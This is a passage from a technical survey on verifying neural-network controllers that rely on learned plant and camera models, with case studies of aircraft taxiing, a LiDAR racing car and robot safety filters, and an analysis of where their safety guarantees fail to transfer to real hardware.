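For L = 1 the sum is e·T. With an error of 0.01 m per step over 50 steps, the bound is about 11.6 m for L = 1.1 and 0.5 m for L = 1, and it stays below 0.1 m for L = 0.9. To bring the bound below 0.1 m with L = 1.1, the surrogate's error would have to be less than 0.1 mm per step.

A controller that corrects deviations pulls neighbouring trajectories together. This lowers L, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the difference between two states, and may tighten the error bound more than a better surrogate would. The engineer can calculate L because it depends only on the network and the controller. Only e, the bound on the surrogate's one-step error, depends on the plant, and it has to hold in the states that the plant actually visits. If the plant leaves the region where e is valid, the error bound no longer holds. The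 bound is often pessimistic, since few systems stretch every difference by the maximum at every step. Reachable sets that include a disturbance of size e at each step can give tighter results.

### Bounding whole trajectories

Conformal prediction can avoid this growth by using the largest deviation over an entire run as the recorded error. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, compared this with the simpler approach of bounding each time step separately. With separate bounds, covering all 50 steps with 90 per cent probability requires each bound to hold with 99.8 per cent probability, which takes at least 499 calibration runs. They used 1,000, and the two approaches gave nearly the same results in most tasks.

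One method trains the surrogate and the controller together, so that the controller prefers behaviour that the surrogate predicts well. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, this method could guarantee safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, while controllers from other methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20. In a drone task, two of the competing controllers also did well on verified safety, but only because they had learned to keep the drone almost still.

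Their guarantee is a product of several probabilities, and with 2,000 test starts, the settings they chose limit it to about 83 per cent even if every start passes. Their theorem also assumes that the conformal bound has its stated coverage for every fixed starting state. Ordinary calibration provides that coverage only on average over starting states, as with the dry and wet roads, so the experiments don't establish that this assumption holds.

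In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) calibrate over whole planning problems, each with its own obstacles, start and goal. For each problem, they take all plans that succeed in the simple model, execute them on the true system and record the largest deviation. The conformal bound q is a quantile of these maxima. For a new problem, they enlarge every obstacle by q, shrink the goal by q and can use any planner on the modified problem.

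Because the bound covers all successful plans, it also guards against selection bias when the planner chooses one. In practice people can execute only a finite selection of plans, and the protection weakens for plans unlike those. The calibration also requires running plans on the true system that may end in a collision. The resulting probability is over planning problems drawn at random, so one particular warehouse layout could fail every time.

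All these guarantees depend on new cases resembling the calibration data, and a planner can violate this assumption by choosing actions that are rare in the data. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which bounds the error of models learned from images, calibrates on the same expert runs used to train the models and argues that the planner will encounter similar transitions. Adaptive versions of conformal prediction adjust the bound while the robot is running.

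### The margin that a safety index needs

A controller that measures its state afresh at every step doesn't have to worry about drift over 50 steps. It needs a margin for one step. Let φ be a safety index, which is zero or negative in the safe region, and let K be the most that φ can change per unit of distance between two states. If the surrogate predicts the next state x̂ and the true next state lies within e of it, then

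φ(true next state) ≤ φ(x̂) + K·e

The controller should therefore accept an action only if φ(x̂) ≤ −K·e. The plant then stays in the safe region for that step, and the same argument applies to the next one.

Some permitted action must also achieve this margin. The braking example's original index, φ = v²/12 − d, fails because full braking in the surrogate only keeps it constant. With an index built for weaker brakes, φ = v²/10 − d, a tenth of a second of full braking from 20 m/s at the surrogate's 6 m/s² lowers the index by 0.394 m. The real car brakes at 5 m/s², so it ends up 0.1 m/s faster and 0.005 m closer to the wall than predicted, which puts the index 0.394 m above its predicted value. This error exactly cancels the predicted decrease, so if the real brakes were any weaker, the car would leave the safe region.

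Xiao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*, prove a theorem of this kind and then test their method on a real car, which few of these papers do. Their margin adds up limits on three errors: in the predicted motion without any action, in the predicted effect of the action, and in the estimate of outside conditions such as drag. If the limits hold, the car never leaves the safe region. They note that the margin can be estimated statistically, but that exact limits on a network's errors are hard to obtain.

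The one-tenth-scale car had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, in some runs while dragging a box or a chair. Xiao and colleagues trained the model in simulation, then tuned it on real driving data amounting to 0.1 per cent of the simulated data. The tuning made its predictions almost ten times more accurate.

| Safety rate on the real car | Nothing attached | Box | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
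| Model tuned on real data | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Model from simulation only | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The tuning helped, even with loads that appear in neither data set. But under the theorem's conditions every entry would be 1.00, so at least one condition did not hold on the real car. The tuned model had its lowest rate on the car with nothing attached, the set-up that had supplied the real driving data.

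## Aircraft taxiing verified with generated camera images

The controllers discussed so far take numbers as input, such as a distance, a speed or a glucose reading. Many newer controllers use camera images instead. Verifying one requires knowing which images the camera could produce in each state, and no formula gives them. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) therefore train a network to generate the images. This surrogate replaces the camera and the scene in front of it, while two ordinary equations still describe how the aircraft moves.

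The vehicle is a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A camera on the right wing looks down the runway. From each image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, the angle between its direction and the runway's. A simple rule then sets the steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 m from the centreline, and that it moves towards the centre.

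### Why the images need a model

The steering network receives a grey image of 8 × 16 pixels, cropped and shrunk from the camera's view. Even at this size, there are far too many possible images to check exhaustively. The aircraft's state has two variables, so dividing the range of each into 128 intervals gives 16,384 cells, which software can check one by one. The image has 128 variables, one per pixel, and dividing the range of each in two would give about 3.4 × 10³⁸ cells.

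Nearly all of those cells contain patterns that no camera would produce on a runway. The engineer needs only the images that look like this runway from a given position, but she can't write down a mathematical condition for "looks like a runway". Some researchers calculate the image from the geometry of the scene, which requires an exact mapping from state to image. Others add small disturbances to the pixels of known images, but this leaves out larger changes such as different lighting or skid marks.

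### A network that draws the runway

The generator of Katz and colleagues takes p, θ and two *latent variables*, extra inputs that account for differences between images from the same p and θ. For example, the aircraft's position along the runway is not part of the state, but it affects whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 simulator images from a single 200 m stretch of runway, with p up to 11 m to either side and θ up to 30 degrees. They trained it as part of a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, which pairs the generator with a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator is trained to estimate whether an image comes from the simulator or the generator, while the generator is trained to produce images that make those estimates wrong.

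Verification tools work best on plain layers of ReLU units, so the team trained a simpler network, with four layers of 256 units, to copy the generator's images. They also tried training a simple network directly against the discriminator, but it produced only images of the gaps between the dashes. A proof with that generator would not have covered any image with a dash in view.

The state space has more cells than there were training images, so at least 6,384 of the 16,384 cells contained no image. In those cells, the generator's output depends on what it learned from neighbouring states.

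### The proof for the joined network

The generator's output has the same format as the steering network's input, so Katz and colleagues joined the two into one network with four inputs. For each cell, a solver finds the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values. The equations of motion turn this range into a box of possible next states, and every cell the box touches counts as a possible successor. A cell is safe if no chain of successors starting from it leads off the runway.

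The proof succeeded for every starting position on the runway, as long as the heading error was reasonably small. It was inconclusive when the aircraft started near the edge and pointed outwards. From all states within 10 m of the centreline and 10 degrees of the correct heading, the aircraft reaches a small region around the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

These results hold for the images that the generator can produce with latent values between −0.8 and 0.8. The original range was −1 to 1, but the generator often produced flawed images near those limits, so the team narrowed it, removing 36 per cent of the latent space. Removing images can only make a proof easier, and it is harmless only if the camera never produces similar images.

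### Tighter proofs about the same generator

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) made these proofs much stronger in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* by removing two sources of excess in the reachable sets. The first arises within a single step, where the original method pairs any state in a cell with any steering angle that occurs in that cell, as does the faster method in Everett's point-mass example. Cai and colleagues analyse the networks and the equations of motion together, which pairs each state only with its own steering angles.

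The second source is rounding to whole cells after every step. Chaining two or three steps into one large network and rounding only at the end reduces it. In the taxiing example, the final region around the centre shrank from 661 cells with the original method to 383 with joint analysis and 240 with two chained steps.

Rounding adds the most error when the system moves slowly relative to the cell size. In a second example, a car has to brake for a stationary vehicle, and its controller acts 20 times a second. The cells are 0.6 m long, and a car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 0.015 m per step. Once the reachable set touches the next cell, however, the method assumes the car could be anywhere in it. A car moving at 0.3 m/s can therefore appear to advance a whole cell per step, or 12 m/s, until it hits the obstacle. When it rounded after every step, the method proved none of the 10,000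 cells safe. With three chained steps, it proved 2,669 safe. Simulations found failures in another 3,463, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided.

A controller that acts more often usually performs better but is harder to verify in this way. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) measured this trade-off for the taxiing aircraft and added a method for verifying a controller that acts continuously.

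| Steering updates per second | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cells proved safe | 90% | 89% | 76% | 0% | 84% |

The 0 per cent results from the rounding and is not evidence that the aircraft would leave the runway. The 84 per cent comes from the continuous method, which replaces the joined network in each cell with a linear function plus an error range. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used two verification tools to check these ranges, but the tools reached no answer for about 80 per cent of the cells, in some cases after 12 hours. They confirmed most of the rest and refuted a few, where the network's output went about 5 per cent beyond the range. Widening all the ranges by 10 per cent lowered the 84 per cent to 83 per cent. Even as a statement about the generator, the result therefore depends on an unproved error bound for most cells.

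In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) resolved the 3,868 cells that were still undecided in the braking example. They combined several kinds of analysis, including one that works backwards from the collision, and used 1,043 hours of GPU computing. All but one of the cells were safe, and the remaining cell contained a failure.

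These improvements did not bring the theorem closer to a real camera, because the studies reused existing image generators. The taxiing studies kept the generator of Katz and colleagues. Akinwande and colleagues used the braking generator that Cai and colleagues had released, and measured how well it reproduces images it was not trained on. It scored 0.449 for structural similarity, where identical images score 1. It gets the overall brightness about right but loses the structure of the scene. The braking example now has a complete answer, but that answer applies only to a car whose camera produces these poor copies of a simulated road.

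### How close the generated images are

Katz and colleagues proposed a measure of the match between generator and camera. Write oᵢ for a training image, sᵢ for the state it shows, and G(z, s) for the image that the generator draws with latent values z. A solver finds the nearest image that the generator can produce:

Dᵢ = min over z of ‖oᵢ − G(z, sᵢ)‖

The distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, so changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. The *recall* at a tolerance r is the share of training images with Dᵢ ≤ r. A generator that never draws centreline dashes has low recall, because every training image with a dash in view is far from anything it can produce. The measure showed that the discarded generator was worse than the one the team kept.

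Recall is the right measure for safety because missing some real images that the generator cannot produce can lead to false assurance. Extra generated images can only cause false alarms or inconclusive results.

But a high recall does not make the surrogate an over-approximation, because the steering network may respond differently to two images that are close to each other. For the generator the team kept, the worst match differed slightly from the simulator's image in the angle of the runway's edge line. The difference in pixels is small, but a network might use that angle to estimate heading. To account for such differences, the team would have needed to bound how much the steering can change within distance r and add that bound to the range of steering angles in every cell.

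Katz and colleagues also calculated recall on the generator's training images. Akinwande and colleagues used held-out images and trained a new generator with latent variables that represent physical quantities such as lighting. For the taxiing images, the new generator's typical pixel error was 0.0320, compared with 0.0407 for the older generator of nearly the same size. For grayscale images of the braking scene, structural similarity rose from 0.449 to 0.713.

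They call their generator a world model, although it only draws the scene for a given state and does not predict how the scene will change. Its physical latent variables make the theorem easier to interpret, because an engineer can compare a range of lighting levels with those at the airport. A range of −0.8 to 0.8 for an abstract variable corresponds to no particular weather or time of day. They had used a generator of this type to decide over 80 per cent of the cells in the colour version of the braking example.

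A more accurate network can make the proof harder. In the colour example, Akinwande and colleagues compared networks that estimate distance from the image. In ten hours of computing, they verified only 10 cells with the most accurate network, which had an average error of 0.17 m, but 120 with a simpler one, which had an average error of 0.38 m. Their main result uses the simpler type.

### Matching only what the controller responds to

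An image affects the aircraft only through the steering angle it produces. The generated images therefore don't have to look like the camera's. Write C for the controller, and suppose that in every state s,

{C(o) : o is a possible camera image in s} ⊆ {C(ô) : ô is a possible generated image in s}

If the surrogate can produce every action that the real camera can cause, and the equations of motion are correct, then the surrogate is an over-approximation and the safety proof transfers. The condition on actions concerns one or two numbers per image instead of 128 or more pixels. The surrogate can therefore leave out clouds, grass and distant buildings if the controller ignores them.

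Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Model for Closed-loop Verification of End-to-End Vision-based Controller*, use this idea in training. Their loss function adds two terms. One measures the difference in pixels, with more weight on objects such as the car ahead. The other measures the difference between the controller's actions:

‖C(ô) − C(o)‖²

They also removed the latent variables, so the surrogate produces exactly one image per state. They tested it on a braking car and three standard control tasks, all using 96 × 96 pixel images. For each task they ran the system with the original images and with the generated ones, and recorded the largest deviation between the two runs. The table gives the conformal bound on this deviation, which covers 95 per cent of new runs.

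| Surrogate | Pole on a cart | Car on a hill | Pendulum | Braking car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN with latent variables | 1.472 | 0.054 | 0.358 | 0.012 |
| One image per state, pixel term only | 0.111 | 0.029 | 0.054 | 0.008 |
| One image per state, both terms | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.007 |

Changing the generator produced most of the gain, and the action term reduced the bound by a further 9 to 24 per cent. A proof can succeed only if the bound is small enough, because the pole has to end within 12 degrees (0.21 radians) of upright and Geng and colleagues enlarge the final reachable set by the bound in every variable. A bound of 0.093 is nearly half of this limit, while 1.472 is seven times the limit.

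Unlike the tighter reachable sets, a smaller bound of this kind brings the theorem closer to the original system, within the usual limits of conformal prediction. In these tasks, though, the original system is itself a simulation. Another version of the paper omits the conformal step, certifies only the surrogate and leaves transfer to the original system for future work.

Generating only one image per state also omits variation in what the camera sees. On the runway, the same p and θ can give an image with a centreline dash or one without. A network that outputs a single image and is trained to minimise squared pixel error will tend to produce the average of the two, with a faint grey dash that the camera never records. If the steering network responds differently to the two real images, a single generated image can't reproduce both responses. Geng and colleagues rely on the error bound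 to cover such variation, and they did not test the runway case.

Matching the response also ties the surrogate to one controller. If the engineer retrains the steering network, it may begin to respond to details that the surrogate's training did not require it to reproduce, so she must measure the match again. If the action term dominates the training, the surrogate could generate images that look nothing like the scene but produce the right actions in the training states. Geng and colleagues gave this term a weight of only 0.001. Akinwande and colleagues avoid dependence on the controller by training on the images alone.

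### Shadows, rain and missing markings

Recall on the training images gives no information about conditions missing from them. If every image shows a clear runway at one time of day, the recall is the same whether or not afternoon shadows fall across the runway. Katz and colleagues state that the measure assumes representative training data and leave other weather and times of day to future work.

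Some changes, such as a uniformly darker day, may matter little. A preparation step shifts every pixel in an image by the same amount so that all the steering network's images have the same average brightness, which would largely cancel out uniform darkening but not a shadow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shadow covers a quarter of the image and darkens that part by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the shift, the 32 pixels in shadow are 0.3 too dark and the other 96 are 0.1 too bright, which gives a distance of about 2 from the same image without a shadow. The solver that calculates recall could detect this difference, but only if someone gave it an image with a shadow.

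In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) show how much such conditions can matter. They tested an earlier taxiing network from Boeing in X-Plane, without a generator, and varied the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. It did so in only 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 runs, and in 9.1 per cent it left the runway.

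The network did badly in dim early-morning light and on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image. Switching off shadows in the simulator fixed the afternoon problem. The aircraft also veered off about 1,450 m along the runway, where another runway crosses it and hides the markings. A tyre mark had almost no effect. When Fremont and colleagues gave the steering rule the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates, every failure they retested disappeared.

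These failure rates are for a different network from the one Katz and colleagues verified. But a generator trained on 200 m of clear runway would probably not produce images of the shadow or the crossing, so a proof based on it would not have covered either.

An engineer also cannot easily guess which conditions to add. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) also analysed a taxiing network at different times of day. The aircraft's evening shadow made little difference, the controller did better at night, and well-lit runway markings caused failures. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) compared the camera-based system with one that receives its exact state. The camera caused extra failures mainly near the runway's edges, where it captures little of the runway if the aircraft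 points outwards. Katz and colleagues had attributed their own inconclusive cells in that area to the aircraft having too little time to turn, but misread images may contribute as well.

Fremont and colleagues retrained the steering network on images from the full range of times, weather and positions, including the conditions missing from the original training data. Successful runs rose to 82 per cent, and performance no longer depended on time of day or clouds. The network still failed at the crossing, because few of the new images showed the crossing. A generator trained on the same mix of images could have the same weakness there, and an average over all images would barely reflect it.

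All the images in these studies come from simulators, so no team that verified a controller with a generator compared the generator's output with real photographs. Akinwande and colleagues name training on real camera data as a next step. With a real wing camera, the generator would also have to cover the effects of dirt on the lens, glare and sensor faults. An engineer could compare the generator with a real camera without a new proof, by taxiing an aircraft by hand, recording images together with its measured position, and calculating how far each image, and the resulting steering angle, lies from what the generator allows in that state.

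## A racing car verified in a model and driven in a real hallway

The taxiing studies were done only in simulators. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) also tested a physical system, a small racing car that steers by laser scanner. They trained neural-network controllers for the car, tried to verify each one, then drove the car with them in a real hallway and counted the crashes.

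The plant model consisted of hand-written equations of motion, with parameters fitted to the car, and a geometric model of the scanner. It was not a neural network, so the experiment shows how a closed-loop proof can fare on hardware even without the error a learned surrogate would add.

### The car and its model

The car is one tenth of full size and drives at constant throttle through hallways with right-hand turns. Its only sensor is a *LiDAR*, a scanner that sends out laser rays and measures how far each travels before hitting something. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but the verification software could handle only about 40, and the controllers the team ran on the car use 21. Ten times a second, the network turns these 21 distances into a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees.

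For the motion, the team used a standard bicycle model with four variables: two for position, one for speed and one for heading. With the fitted parameters, the speed v changes at the rate

v̇ = −1.633·v + 1.633·0.2·(u − 4)

where u is the throttle setting. At the constant setting of 16, the car stops accelerating at 0.2·(16 − 4) = 2.4 m/s. The model ignores sideways slip, which is usually small at such speeds.

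The scanner model uses trigonometry to calculate that a ray leaving at an angle α from the perpendicular to a wall at distance d travels d/cos α. With the wall 1 m away, a ray at 60 degrees travels 2 m. The distance measured along a ray almost parallel to the wall is very sensitive to the car's heading. Between 75 and 76 degrees, it rises from 3.86 to 4.13 m, so an uncertainty of one degree in the heading makes the distance uncertain by 27 cm.

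This sensitivity makes the reachable sets grow quickly, so the team split the car's 20 cm range of starting positions in the middle of the hallway into 0.5 cm slices and verified each one separately. If that failed, they tried 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm slices, and gave up after ten hours at the smallest size. "Not verified" therefore means the software produced no answer, not that it found a collision.

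The property to prove was that, for 7 seconds, the car never comes within 0.3 m of either wall. In that time it takes the first turn and gets about halfway down the next hallway.

### Ten runs in each hallway

The team tested twelve controllers on the car, six trained with a reinforcement learning algorithm called DDPG and six with TD3, a later variant designed to make training more stable. Each controller made ten runs with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall. This test is weaker than the verified property, because a car that passes 0.2 m from a wall violates the property without crashing.

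The tables in the 2019 preprint list seven of the twelve controllers as verified, while those in the published version, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), list ten. One hardware result also differs. In the table below, D stands for DDPG and T for TD3. Controllers numbered 1 to 3 have two layers of 64 units, and those numbered 4 to 6 have two layers of 128.

| Controller | Verified, 2019 | Verified, 2020 | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
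|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Yes | Yes | 9 | 0 |
| D2 | Yes | Yes | 9 | 2 |
| D3 | No | No | 10 | 8 |
| D4 | No | Yes | 10 | 8 |
| D5 | No | Yes | 7 | 4 |
| D6 | No | No | 9 | 0 |
| T1 | Yes | Yes | 8 | 9 |
| T2 | Yes | Yes | 10 | 9 |
| T3 | Yes | Yes | 10 | 9 |
| T4 | Yes | Yes | 9 | 9 |
| T5 | Yes | Yes | 9 | 9 (2019) or 5 (2020) |
| T6 | No (software crashed) | Yes | 9 | 9 |

Adding up the runs by verdict gives the following totals, which are not the team's own figures.

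| Safe runs | Verified controllers | Controllers not verified |
|---|---|---|
| Covered, 2019 tables | 64 of 70 (91%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Uncovered, 2019 tables | 47 of 70 (67%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| Covered, 2020 tables | 90 of 100 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Uncovered, 2020 tables | 64 of 100 (64%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

With the reflective surfaces uncovered, every controller crashed at least once, so none of the safety results proved in the model held in the real hallway. D1 crashed in all ten runs and D2 in eight, although the software had proved both safe.

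### Rays that read as open space

False scanner readings caused most of the crashes. When a laser ray hits a shiny surface at certain angles, it bounces away from the car instead of returning. The scanner then reports its maximum range, which the team had set to 5 m, as if there were no wall there. In a hallway, a long reading normally marks an opening, so a false one can plausibly make the controller steer towards a wall.

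The scanner model excludes such readings because it allows only one distance for each ray in each state. It therefore isn't an over-approximation of the real scanner, and the proofs don't establish what the controller does after a reflection. Covering the reflective surfaces removed most reflections but not all, and Ivanov and colleagues attribute the remaining crashes to reflections too.

The model was fairly accurate for rays that did return. Ivanov and colleagues parked the car in a known position and compared real scans with the predicted ones. In the published version, they report that more than 90 per cent of the returning rays were within 5 cm of the prediction. They suspect that the larger errors came from measuring the car's heading imprecisely.

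The team also reproduced the crashes in simulation by randomly dropping five rays near the turn. The share of safe runs fell to 24 per cent for D1, 51 per cent for D5, 75 per cent for T1 and 83 per cent for T4. On the real car, these controllers had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten uncovered runs, which is nearly the same order. The equations of motion were therefore probably not the main problem.

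The fault was hard to repair even once it was known. The team tried to train a controller that tolerates missing rays, but neither algorithm produced one. A proof that allows for any pattern of reflections would also take a lot of computation, because if each of the 21 rays can either return or go missing, there are 2²¹, or about two million, possible scans for every state.

### Did verification predict safe driving?

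In the covered hallway, where the scanner model was accurate, the verified controllers were safe in about nine of ten runs, and so were the controllers that the software had failed to verify. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour there. The result supports the model, since a car that is safe in an accurate model should mostly be safe in reality, but it does not show that an engineer could have used the verification results to pick the safer controllers.

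In the uncovered hallway, the verified controllers did somewhat better, but the difference rests on little data. In the 2019 tables, the unverified group would have matched the verified group with five more safe runs. The gap is wider in the 2020 tables, but the unverified group has only two controllers, one with eight safe runs and one with none. Ten runs also give little evidence about a single controller. A controller that crashes in a quarter of its runs still has about a 6 per cent chance of completing ten in a row.

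The team also suggests that a controller that is hard to verify may be fragile. If the software needs very small slices, a slight change in the starting position probably changes the car's path a lot, and so may missing rays. At first sight, the results in the 2020 tables fit this suggestion. The seven controllers verified with 0.5 cm slices were safe in 52 of 70 uncovered runs (74 per cent), compared with 12 of 30 for the three that needed 0.2 cm slices and 8 of 20 for the two never verified (40 per cent each).

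However, six of the seven controllers that were easy to verify were trained with TD3, and all the difficult ones were trained with DDPG. The training algorithm alone therefore separates the results about as well as ease of verification does. In the 2019 tables, the TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 uncovered runs and the DDPG controllers in 22 of 60. Among the DDPG controllers, there is no sign that those easier to verify were safer. D2, the easiest of them to verify in 2020, was safe in only two runs, while D3, which the software never verified, was safe in eight.

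TD3 may have produced smoother controllers that are easier to verify and less sensitive to missing rays. If so, difficulty verifying a controller would be a useful warning that it may be sensitive to missing rays. But twelve controllers from two algorithms are too few to rule out some other advantage of TD3.

### A learned model of the missing rays

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) added the reflections to the scanner model in a follow-up, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*. They trained a network to predict which rays go missing at the car's current position and heading. The model sets those rays to the maximum range and computes the others from the geometry. A network that generates whole scans, like the image generators for taxiing, is poorly suited to this because its output changes smoothly, while a reflected ray's reading jumps from perhaps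 1 m to 5 m.

The training data were 115 recorded runs from the original experiment. Using this partly learned plant model, the team verified T2 together with a second network meant to restore the missing distances before the controller receives the scan. They proved that the modeled car takes the turn safely from the same 20 cm range of starting positions. The proof needed 8,236 slices, which took an average of three hours each.

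Waite and colleagues trained on all the recordings and kept none for testing. On these same recordings, the network used in the proof got all 21 rays right in 87 per cent of scans. As a further check, they simulated four of the original controllers with the learned reflections but without the restoring network, and compared the results with the real runs.

| Safe runs | D3 | T2 | T5 | D6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
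| Real car, uncovered hallway | 80% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Simulation with learned reflections | 88% | 92% | 98% | 29% |

The 90 per cent figure for T5 matches the 2019 table rather than the published one. Waite and colleagues consider the simulation close enough to reality for verification, but all four controllers did better in simulation than in reality. For the first three, chance could easily produce differences this large in ten real runs. If D6 were safe 29 per cent of the time, as in simulation, it would have only a 3 per cent chance of crashing ten times in a row, so the learned model probably overestimates the safety of this controller, the worst of the four. The team left testing the newly verified system on the real car to future work.

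Two members of the team later worked on *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), which says that the validity of generative models as surrogates for the real environment "remains in question". Geng, Waite and colleagues measure how far a network's estimate of the state is from the true state, without modeling the sensor. They then use conformal prediction to bound this error separately in each region of the state space. The bound can be wide near a shiny corner and narrow elsewhere.

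In a simulation where a car climbs a hill using blurred images, seven regions reduced the total width of the reachable sets to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best time-varying bounds, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48.

### Later tests on hardware

Some teams verify the car's next movements while it drives. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, tested this in simulation and on the same type of racing car. After the learned controller chooses an action, the car's computer calculates the reachable set for that action. If the set touches a wall or an obstacle, a safety controller takes over. The learned controller regains control only after its choices have been safe for 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds.

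This check could stop a bad steering command caused by a missing ray, because it examines the command and not the scan that produced it. However, it needs a map of the surroundings and a correct estimate of the car's position, and it relies on another bicycle model with fitted parameters.

Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, verified a controller with two layers of eight units that makes a wheeled robot follow a given path. On the physical robot, a large vision-language model planned the path from a photograph and a written instruction. In both reported examples, the robot stayed inside the computed reachable set. This is more informative than the absence of a crash, because the safety proof relies on these sets, but two examples cannot show how often the robot would leave them. Nath and colleagues also verified controllers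 using neural networks as plant models, but reported only simulation results for these.

Other work has also used learned plant models on hardware. Xiao and colleagues used one for a one-tenth-scale car, but their theorem assumed limits on the model's error that nobody had proved. *Neural Barriers* (2026) describes a 38-gram drone whose safety controller has to keep it at least 1 m from the centre of each obstacle. A network predicts the part of the drone's motion that the equations miss, and it can train during the flight on the last 60 seconds of data. A claim about the physical drone needs measurements of that drone, which these data provide. But each round of training changes the network, so a proof about the old version does not automatically cover the new one.

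The closest test of reachable sets computed for a neural plant model appears to be in Shen and Chou (2026), *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*. A robot arm pushes a T-shaped block to a target without letting it enter a forbidden area. A network predicts how the block moves, and the software computes reachable sets for many candidate plans about ten times a second. The planner penalizes plans whose sets touch the forbidden area, so it avoids them where it can.

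The sets allow for a small error in the block's starting position but not for errors in the network's predictions. Shen and Chou state that the guarantees apply to the learned dynamics and suggest adding a measured error bound, for example from conformal prediction. They show one successful run on the real arm and call the hardware evaluation qualitative. The run shows that the computation is fast enough for a real robot, but a single run, compared with 240 in the hallway experiment, can't establish how often the block would leave the computed sets.

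## Robot safety filters computed inside learned world models

Some failures are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to describe with equations, such as sweets spilling out of an open bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter that keeps a robot arm from causing such failures. They trained a *world model*, a network that predicts how the robot's surroundings respond to its actions, and computed the filter entirely inside it. The network learns both a representation of the state and how that state changes, using recorded images and actions. In the taxiing studies, by contrast, a network generated the camera images, but ordinary equations modelled the aircraft's motion.

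### From camera images to a decision

An *encoder* compresses the current camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z. A *transition model* takes z and an action a and predicts the next latent state z′. It can use each prediction as its next input, so it can predict many steps ahead without a new image. Researchers call the resulting sequence of predicted states an *imagined* future.

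People label the recorded images that show a failure, and a small classifier ℓ learns from these labels. Its output ℓ(z) is negative if the latent state shows a failure and positive otherwise. But once sweets are visible on the table, it is too late to act. The filter therefore needs a second function, the *safety value* V, which indicates whether the robot can still avoid a failure. V is defined by the *safety Bellman equation*:

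V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

The value V(z) of a state z is the lower of two numbers: how safe the state is now, and the value of the best next state any action can lead to. If V(z) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. If the model predicts several possible next states for an action, the equation uses the average of their values.

In the braking example, let ℓ be the distance d to the wall. V is then the distance that would remain if the car braked fully from now until it stopped. For the surrogate, which brakes at 6 m/s², V = d − v²/12, which is the earlier safety index with its sign reversed. At 20 m/s and 36 m from the wall, V is 2.7 m for the surrogate but −4 m for the real car, which brakes at 5 m/s². The surrogate's error therefore carries over into V, even if the engineer solves the equation perfectly.

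At every step, the filter predicts the next latent state for the action that the robot's task policy proposes. If V at that state is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. If not, a *safety policy* takes over and chooses the action with the highest predicted V.

### A learned value function is not a certificate

If the model predicts one next state per action and the equation holds exactly in every latent state, the states where V is zero or positive form an invariant set, because none is a failure and some action in each leads to another state in the set. That would be a theorem about the world model, like the one Wei and Liu proved for their network.

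Nakamura and colleagues do not prove such a theorem. Their latent states have hundreds of numbers or more, far too many to solve the equation exactly, so they train another network to approximate V by reinforcement learning. Training starts from the latent states of recorded images and uses short imagined futures, of 25 steps in one experiment. It also uses a slightly altered equation, which is sure to have a unique solution:

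V(z) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(z) + γ·min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

The constant γ is below 1 but ends up very close to 1. Training reduces only the average difference between the two sides of this equation. Unlike Abate and colleagues, the team has no solver that searches for states where the difference is large.

Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation of a safety filter lacks formal assurances because the world model, the classifier and the value function may all contain errors. A robot failure despite such a filter therefore doesn't refute any theorem. The experiments are evidence of the mistakes a safety analysis can make when it relies on a learned model, and the mistakes that come from the model itself would also affect a proof about it.

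These errors can be small when the data cover the task well. The team could calculate the true safety value for a simulated car with three state variables. In tests from 250 starting states where the car could stay safe, a filter working from images kept it safe in 240, and a filter trained on the car's exact state kept it safe in 246.

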